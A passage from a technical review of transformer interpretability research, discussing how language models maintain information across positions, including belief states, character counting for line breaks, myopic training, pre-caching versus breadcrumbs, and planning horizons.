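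Layer 1 takes the embeddings as input, so the 5.1 percent must come directly from tokens 1 and 2. By the end of layer 1, the parent's code makes up 99.1 percent of the variance at position 2, and hardly any trace of token 2 itself remains there. Layer 2 therefore probably copies the parent's code from position 2 instead of recomputing it from the two tokens. Patching position 2 would test this, but Cagnetta and Acevedo did not intervene on this model.

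The symbol above tokens 1 to 8 is a better case, because tokens 1 and 2 are still nearby if three tokens count as local evidence. In layer 3, its code has a strength of 83 percent at token 8, 71 percent at token 9 and 42 percent at token 10. The strength then stays between 7 and 14 percent through token 15, and the code disappears at token 16. Tokens 9 to 15 contain some evidence about this symbol, because they nearly determine the symbol above tokens 9 to 16, and knowing that second symbol would leave about eight of the 32 candidates for the first. But the joint fit includes both symbols, so the code's strength measures only what goes beyond this evidence. The model therefore actively maintains the first symbol for up to seven tokens after token 8.

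The code disappears at token 16 because the model can then identify the symbol above tokens 1 to 16. That symbol summarises everything those tokens imply about the rest of the sentence, so the symbol below it no longer helps predict the rest.

### The staircase in the autocorrelation

If a few codes persist for known stretches, it should be possible to predict the autocorrelation from them. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured it backwards from token 31, the last one the model reads. Three hidden symbols matter there, and each can add to the autocorrelation only from the position where its last token has arrived:

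| Symbol above | Complete at | Contributes at lags |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 29 and 30 | Token 30 | 1 |
| Tokens 25 to 28 | Token 28 | 1 to 3 |
| Tokens 17 to 24 | Token 24 | 1 to 7 |

The measured curve falls in steps at these places. In layer 4 it falls by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4, and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8. The researchers fitted the codes at each position separately, without using any correlations between positions, so the match isn't built into the method.

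In layer 4, the predicted codes account for 55 to 95 percent of the autocorrelation, with a better fit at longer lags. At lags 1 to 3, the separate codes for the three symbols together account for 32 to 52 percent, and combinations of symbols that no sum of separate codes can capture account for another 30 to 44 percent. At lags 4 to 7, the symbol above tokens 17 to 24 alone accounts for 74 to 83 percent, even though its code makes up only 1.3 percent of the variance at token 31.

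The staircase grew during training as the model learned the grammar one level at a time. The loss fell in steps that matched the theoretical values for each level. Once the model had learned two levels, only lag 1 stood out in the autocorrelation of layer 4. The plateau at lags 1 to 3 appeared with the third level, and the plateau at lags 4 to 7 with the fourth. Each plateau appeared one stage after the model had learned the symbol responsible for it. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest that the model starts carrying a symbol forward when it begins to learn the next level up, which it assembles from that symbol, but they have not tested this.

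Before training, the autocorrelation was positive and flat across lags, and it grew with depth. An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly over the preceding tokens, so every position receives nearly the same average. Even a random network's activations can therefore persist across positions, and persist more in deeper layers.

### How much this says about natural text

The experiment shows that a transformer can learn active maintenance from next-token prediction alone, but not that a model does this when reading a privacy notice. In the grammar, the tokens that follow a pair hardly reveal the pair's parent, so a model would have difficulty predicting well without maintaining that information. The notice repeats evidence of its register every few words, so a model could predict most of it well without carrying the register forward.

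The longest clear case in the grammar model also spans only seven tokens, compared with tens or hundreds for slow directions in Gemma-2-2B. The tree's boundaries always fall at the same positions, so the model can learn exactly when each symbol stops being useful, whereas a section of a real document can end anywhere. The persistent codes have mostly gone in the grammar model's last layer, where at token 31 the next token accounts for 31 percent of the variance and the current one for 7 percent. In pretrained models, however, the autocorrelation stays high in the deepest layers.

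### Belief states

There is a more general reason to expect persistence. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models. Such a model has a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. An ideal reader can't see the state but can keep a probability for each one, and this list of probabilities is the belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ the probability of emitting token $x$ while moving from state $i$ to state $j$, the belief after reading $x$ is

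$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

In one experiment, the process had three hidden states and three tokens. The ideal beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal when plotted, and a linear regression on the transformer's final activations recovered it. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which activation, the pattern disappeared. In another process, some distinct beliefs give the same next-token prediction but different predictions for later tokens, and the transformer represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs much better ($R^2=0.95$) than distances between next-token predictions (0.31), although the researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to see this.

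*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two hidden processes that influence each other. A linear probe recovered the beliefs about both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the underlying algebra, in which the probability of any future text depends on the past only through the belief state. A perfect predictor therefore needs the belief or something equivalent to it. If the causes behind a text last a long time, the belief will too.

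In the earlier example with two topics, each cue is right 90 percent of the time. After many legal cues, an ideal reader is 99.7 percent sure that the topic is legal. One misleading cue lowers this to 83 percent, while a reader that used only the current token would drop to 10 percent. Ten tokens without any cue also lower the ideal reader's belief to 83 percent.

A persistent belief doesn't require a long memory. A reader that starts from even odds and sees only the last three cues, all legal, is 99.6 percent sure. On text with frequent cues, its beliefs would be almost indistinguishable from those of a reader that had used the whole document. We should therefore expect to find persistent beliefs in a model that predicts well, and finding them doesn't show how far back the evidence came from.

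### Beliefs in pretrained models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models. Each prompt contained 20,000 tokens from one of 40 hidden Markov models, written as strings of letters such as F, Q and V. The language models had not trained on these processes, but linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99.

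To check whether very recent tokens could explain this, the researchers also gave the models sequences in which each letter was independent, and others in which each letter depended only on the one before. For all three kinds of sequence, they tried to decode the belief an ideal reader would form from the last $k$ letters, with $k$ from 1 to 20. For most processes, once $k$ was large enough, decoding worked better on the original sequences than on the simplified ones. The activations therefore reflect more than the dependence of each letter on the one before. But the test covers only the last 20 letters, and on four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were only about as good as those of an ideal reader who saw only the last 4 to 11 letters. A more direct test would use pairs of sequences that end in the same 20 letters but whose earlier letters would lead an ideal reader to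 different beliefs.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The predictions moved towards those that the new belief implies, most clearly in the last third of the layers. Like other steering experiments, this shows that later layers use the belief, but not that it came from earlier positions.

A related experiment is more informative about the source. The researchers steered the belief at all of the last 5,000 positions, one layer at a time. When they steered early layers, the later layers tended to undo the change and restore the original predictions, except in the Gemma models. The later layers can't have copied the original belief from neighbouring positions, because the researchers had changed it there too. The later layers probably rebuilt it from information about the letters themselves, which would be closer to recomputation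 than to storage.

### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried to combine known hidden variables with realistic prose. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight SAE directions at a time. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the steering had a 5 percent chance of moving to a neighbouring direction, so each lasted about 20 tokens. Jerpelea recomputed all stored keys and values at every token so that earlier steering could affect later text only through the words already written. This makes it possible to calculate the ideal belief about which direction was active.

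The activations of a small transformer trained on these documents predicted the ideal belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49. They identified the active direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal reader. A control model was trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so it could not learn the ring, but it still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. The two models were indistinguishable on the text before each document's first switch. Jerpelea concludes that after enough tokens, the evidence from the current stretch is sufficient, and that knowing the previous state helps only immediately after a switch.

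However, each token supplies only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, and telling eight equally likely states apart takes $\ln 8$, or about 2.1 nats, so the model must combine evidence from many tokens. Combining it counts as carrying information across positions if "local" means within five tokens, but most of it doesn't if "local" means within thirty. Register in natural text may well be in between, with evidence that is stronger than in Jerpelea's documents but less evenly spread.

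### Steady values and running values

Nearly all the variables so far keep the same value for a while and then change. A model may also need to follow a quantity that changes as the text goes on, such as the number of open cases in a proof. The study that found slow directions in Gemma-2-2B calls these two kinds "held state" and "live variable", and both names describe only the time course. Whether a value is steady or running is a separate question from whether the nearby text supplies it:

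| | Nearby text supplies the value | Nearby text doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Steady value | Register in an ordinary legal clause | Register in the parking paragraph |
| Running value | The step number just after "Step 7" | The number of characters since the last line break |

The comparison with a labelled quantity that the study's author proposes would be a regression, on texts such as proofs, long programs or reasoning tasks. With $p_{n,t}$ for the projection at token $t$ of document $n$, $y_{n,t}$ for the labelled quantity and $\bar y_n$ for its average in that document, one version would be

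$$p_{n,t}=\alpha+\beta\,\bar y_n+\gamma\,(y_{n,t}-\bar y_n)+\delta t+\text{error}$$

$\gamma$ should be near zero for a direction that reflects only a constant property of the document, but not for one that follows the running quantity. The $\delta t$ term is included because many running quantities grow with position, and so do values along some unrelated directions. The test therefore works better with quantities that rise and fall, such as the number of open cases, than with ones that only rise.

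### Counting characters in a line

The best-studied running value is the length of the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains.

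According to the paper, the model adds up token lengths to get a character count and represents that count along the curve mentioned earlier. Within a family of sparse features, each feature is active over part of the curve, much as each place cell in an animal's brain is active in particular locations. Attention heads then transform the curve to estimate the distance to the line's boundary. The model arranges its estimates in perpendicular directions, so a single linear cut-off can separate the cases that need a line break from those that don't.

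The model can't compute this character count from the last few words alone. If tokens average five characters, an 80-character line has 16 tokens, and making its first word five letters longer should raise the count by five at every later token in the line. Information must therefore cross positions. Each position could attend to all the tokens since the last line break and add up their lengths itself, which would be re-reading. Passing a running total from each token to the next would need a separate layer for every token. A value can therefore change step by step along the text even though the model computes it afresh at every step.

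The researchers confirmed their account with causal interventions and found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count. These results are stronger evidence than a regression because they link the representation to where the model breaks its lines. This ability may vary between models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking task with open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well they do it.

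The regression test can miss a curved representation. Suppose a model represents the count $c$ in a line of 80 characters as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(2\pi c/80)$ and $\sin(2\pi c/80)$. The cosine depends only on the count, but its correlation with the count over a full line is zero because it falls in the first half and rises in the second. A regression on the cosine direction alone would give a $\gamma$ of zero and miss the running count. Fitting a separate average projection for each range of counts would reveal it.

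## Changing the training to see whether models prepare for later positions

A model that counts the characters in a line has little use for the count until the line is nearly full, but Claude 3.5 Haiku also computes it at earlier tokens. Training may have favoured this because later positions need the count, or the model may compute it early only because the same weights run at every position. These explanations are hard to tell apart from a finished model, so some researchers have changed the training.

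These experiments are relevant to the strongest reading of active maintenance, in which training favoured storing information for later use. Whether training did this is a separate question from where the information came from and whether the model uses it.

### How a later error changes an earlier activation

The training loss is the sum of the errors at all positions. Let $h_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ in some layer, and $\ell_i$ the error in predicting the token after it. Later positions read $h_i$ through its keys and values, so their errors depend on it as well:

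$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}=\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i}+\sum_{j>i}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i}$$

Suppose the model predicts "Texas" after "the courts of" near token 580 of the privacy notice, where the correct word is "Delaware". The sum then includes a term for how the activation at token 50 would need to change to make "Delaware" more likely, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes two jobs, predicting the next token and preparing a state for later ones, and notes that the gradients for both pass through the same vector.

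*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two rival explanations for why earlier activations are useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position only because it will be useful at later positions, while in breadcrumbs, what the model computes for the prediction at that position happens to be useful later as well.

To separate the two, they removed the sum over later positions from the gradient and trained models without it, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions. An error at token 580 can still change how token 580 reads token 50, but not what the network computes at token 50. The myopia gap is the increase in loss compared with ordinary training.

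### A task that requires pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparing for later should pay off. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is on with probability $p$. It must output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

A two-layer transformer can do this easily if every position computes its own sine in layer 1 and then adds up the ten preceding sines in layer 2. No position needs its own sine for its own output, so a myopic model has no incentive to compute it. The losses, divided by $p$, were:

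| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned very little. In the ordinary models, linear probes found each position's own sine after layer 1. The probes can't have computed the sine themselves, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation. When $p$ is 0.01, there is a 90 percent chance that no later position will need a given sine, but the model computes it anyway.

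This task also shows that pre-caching differs from persistence. The direction that holds each position's sine is pre-cached, but it has a timescale of one token, because the numbers $x_n$ are independent and its value at each token is unrelated to the last. The sum of the ten preceding sines changes slowly, because neighbouring sums share nine of their ten terms. Its autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $1-k/10$, which falls below $1/e$ at lag 7. If the switch is always on, the current position has to output exactly this sum, so the slow direction is used for the current prediction.

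### The myopia gap in language models

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the present, reading a frozen ordinary model's past states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

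Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 nats with ordinary training and by 1.93 nats with myopic training. The myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit even though its training did not reward preparing for later positions. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a sequence, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but soon fell behind.

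The gap could be small even if the ordinary model gave up much of its accuracy on the next token and made up for it at later positions. The third model in the table tests for this. It read the ordinary model's past states but was trained only to predict the next token, and its loss was just 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model therefore gives up little accuracy on the next token. It might still pre-cache a good deal if it has spare capacity, since storing information for later would then not reduce that accuracy.

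Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters in both ways and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do, but that pre-caching matters more in larger ones. However, the models started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints, so part of the gap may reflect how well each size adapts to a new training rule. Even the largest model is small by current standards. The sequences were again only 64 tokens long, too short to test information that lasts for hundreds of tokens.

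A multiplication experiment shows more clearly what myopic models lose. Wu and colleagues padded the numbers with zeros, which gave the models more positions to compute at but no more information. With longer padding, the ordinary model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers rose to 99 percent, while the myopic model's fell from 39 to 5 percent. Predicting the next padding zero takes no arithmetic, so only errors on the later digits can train the network to calculate at those positions.

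### Splitting the gradient behind one feature

The myopia gap describes a whole model. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask which part of the gradient produced a particular feature. They compute the gradient of each error twice, once normally and once with the activation at position $i$ treated as a constant, which blocks any gradient that would pass through it. Writing the blocked version as $\ell^{\text{sg}}$, they divide the total into

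$$g_{\text{direct}}=\nabla\ell_i-\nabla\ell_i^{\text{sg}},\qquad g_{\text{pre-cached}}=\sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla\ell_j-\nabla\ell_j^{\text{sg}}\big),\qquad g_{\text{shared}}=\sum_j\nabla\ell_j^{\text{sg}}$$

The shared part comes from paths that bypass the activation at position $i$, but it changes what the network computes there because every position uses the same weights. If a feature helps at position 400, the network may also compute it at position 330, even if computing it there doesn't improve any prediction.

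To score a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model once and fit a probe to find the feature's direction $w$. Then they repeat the training with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. At each step, they measure how much each part of the gradient reduces the mismatch

$$R=\tfrac12\big(w\cdot h_i(\theta)-w\cdot h_i(\theta^*)\big)^2$$

between the current weights $\theta$ and the final ones $\theta^*$, and add up the results over the whole run.

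They applied this to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some occupied squares affect which moves are legal next, and others don't. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the three influences were:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
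| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't matter yet, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. Pre-caching contributes, but sharing appears to contribute more. So a feature that is useless for the next token isn't necessarily there because later positions need it. These figures come from a single training run.

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a far larger gap than in GPT-2. The models' tiny size and brief training may explain part of the gap, but the way the gradient was blocked may also contribute. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after the keys and values, whereas Wu and colleagues block it before them, so that later errors can still train the key and value matrices. If the code matches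 the description, some of the extra loss under myopic training may come from attention heads that never learned to read other positions properly.

The direct gradient influenced grammatical features, such as parts of speech, more than pre-caching did, and probes found these features about as well in myopic models as in ordinary ones. The exception was a feature for how far through the original story a token came, which pre-caching influenced more than the direct gradient did in the two middle layers. Of the features tested, this one is closest to a slow direction because its value rises steadily from token to token, but it is only one feature in a very small model.

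### Scores for features in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model twice is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues use a substitute that needs only the finished model. They take passages that strongly activate an SAE feature in layer 15, set the feature to zero at the token where it peaks, and measure how much the model's predictions change there and over the next ten tokens. If $d_{i+1}$ is the change in the prediction of the next token and $d_j$ the change for a later token $j$, the score is

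$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

with each change measured as a KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that the model fits its data perfectly, $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the end of training. It doesn't describe the earlier course of training.

Features for code and the formal structure of text were more common at both extremes. A feature for class and method definitions in programs had the highest score, about 13,711. Legal subject matter evidently doesn't determine whether a feature mainly affects later tokens, since a feature for software licensing terms scored 1,853.5 and one for legal prohibitions and restrictions scored 0.852.

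Scores in the thousands probably reflect a tiny denominator more than storage. In a standard software licence, the next word is often nearly certain. If removing the feature changes that prediction by 0.0001 nats and all later predictions by a combined 0.2 nats, $Q$ is 2,000, although the total effect is modest. Rofin and colleagues average the ratio over passages, so one such passage can dominate a feature's score.

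Rofin and colleagues then tested whether pre-cached features reveal upcoming text. For distances of up to five tokens ahead, they trained a linear map from the layer-15 activation to the future token and checked which feature directions the map relied on. This reliance correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance, so features with high $Q$ contributed less to predicting future tokens than directly useful ones did. They consider this strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain look-ahead.

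This result is good evidence that decoding a future token from an activation doesn't show pre-caching. It is weaker evidence that pre-caching is rare, because a linear map can find only information that predicts a particular word on its own. The map would miss a stored feature that a later position might combine with other information or use only to decide where to attend.

### Planning and its horizon

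Models can plan without pre-caching. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning a word only if its representation of that word causes it to produce the word later and also shapes the words leading up to it. When Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", it activates features for "accountant", which make it write "an" instead of "a". Deleting those features lowered the probability of "an". The features represent a later word, but they help predict the next token, so the direct gradient could have produced them.

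The Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time when completing couplets, but seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports results on rhyming from three model families. As models grew, probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but patching showed that only some models used it there.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how far into the generated text a model's processing of the prompt is still related to what it generates. They compressed the activations over the whole prompt into one of a fixed set of codes, and did the same for the last-layer activation at each generated token. They calculated the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

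The horizon depended on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, mutual information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that ten tokens later. Mutual information stayed high on a path-finding task, where the model reads a list of connections and writes a route between two fixed points. For short routes, the prompt's activations were more informative about the second intermediate point than about the first, which would fit a model working backwards from the goal.

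Part of this could arise without planning, because the list of connections already determines which routes are possible. Comparing correct routes with decoys helps rule that out. Each puzzle had two correct routes and an incorrect decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When the model had written one correct route, its prompt activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy on short puzzles, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The model had therefore done some of the route-finding before writing anything.

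These measurements don't show why the model learned to do that work. Finding the whole route may be the best way to choose its first step, in which case this is breadcrumbs again. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained models to predict several tokens at once. They found no consistent difference in horizon, although accuracy on long routes rose from 60 to 85 percent. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) likewise found that multi-token training did better at path-finding as the training data grew. Multi-token training makes later tokens a direct target at the current position but doesn't remove the gradient that arrives through attention, so the comparison can't measure pre-caching.

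### What this means for persistent directions

A direction that helps predict the next token at every position would persist without any pre-caching. It might still depend on attention to distant tokens, as the sum of sines depends on the ten preceding positions. The source of the information and the reason training favoured it can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Nearby text supplies the information | Attention must bring it from further back |
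|---|---|---|
| Helps predict the next token | "Legal notice" in an ordinary legal clause | "Legal notice" in the parking paragraph, if it affects the wording there |
| Helps only later positions | A single sine in the synthetic task | "Legal notice" stored at a full stop for later tokens to read |

A myopic model could learn everything in the top row, as long as the features it needs along the way are also useful where it computes them. Evidence of breadcrumbs therefore doesn't count against active maintenance. Even the clear case in Cagnetta and Acevedo's grammar model may belong in the top row. The symbol above tokens 1 to 8 helps narrow down each of the next few tokens, so the direct gradient could have taught the model to keep it.

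Where pre-caching could occur also depends on the route the information takes. If tokens 330 and 331 each retrieve "legal notice" directly from the title, neither has to store it for the other, and only the title's activation could be pre-cached. In a relay, later positions get the information from intermediate ones, so pre-caching could explain why the intermediate positions hold it. But they might hold it because it helps their own predictions, with later positions reusing it.

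The model uses the same weights on all text, so the weights that make a head fetch the register in an ambiguous legal clause also run in the parking paragraph. The direction could stay active there, with information from the title, even if it helped neither the current prediction nor any later one. This would count as active maintenance, but it would be a side effect of training on text where the register helps prediction.

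### Scoring slow directions

No published study appears to have scored slow directions for pre-caching. *The Residual Stream Has a Geometry of Time* compares them with attention outputs but doesn't examine gradients or effects on later predictions. A first attempt would take little work, because Rofin and colleagues have already scored features of Gemma 2 2B. Someone could measure how long those features stay active, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did for other features of the model, and compare each feature's duration with its score.

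The score $Q$ isn't well suited to persistent features, though. It is calculated by deleting a feature at one position, and if neighbouring positions hold the same information, later tokens can read it from them. A direction that the model learned to store for later could therefore get a low score because the model stored it in many places. Ten tokens is also too short a range for directions with timescales of 25 tokens or more.

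A better test would delete the direction at every position but separate its two uses. In one run, each position continues with the direction deleted from its own stream but reads intact keys and values from earlier positions. In the other, each position keeps its own stream intact but reads keys and values from a run with the direction deleted. Wu and colleagues already used an attention mechanism that takes past keys and values from a separate model, so the method needs little new machinery. If the loss rises by $\Delta L_{\text{now}}$ in the first run and $\Delta L_{\text{later}}$ in the second, the share due to later use is

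$$\frac{\Delta L_{\text{later}}}{\Delta L_{\text{now}}+\Delta L_{\text{later}}}$$

With rises of 0.02 and 0.005 nats, it would be 20 percent. Fast directions of equal variance would again serve as the control.

Even a high share would show only that later positions use the direction. Breadcrumbs would also predict this if the current position used the direction too. A share near 100 percent would be harder to explain that way, but sharing could still account for it. To test the role of training, an experimenter would need to train ordinary and myopic versions of the same model from scratch on documents of about a thousand tokens, search both for slow directions, and measure how much of the legal signal remains in the parking paragraph. If the signal were just as strong in the myopic model, pre-caching would not be necessary for it. If it were weaker, the cause might be that myopic models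 predict less well, so the comparison should include an ordinary model whose training was stopped early, when it reached the myopic model's loss.
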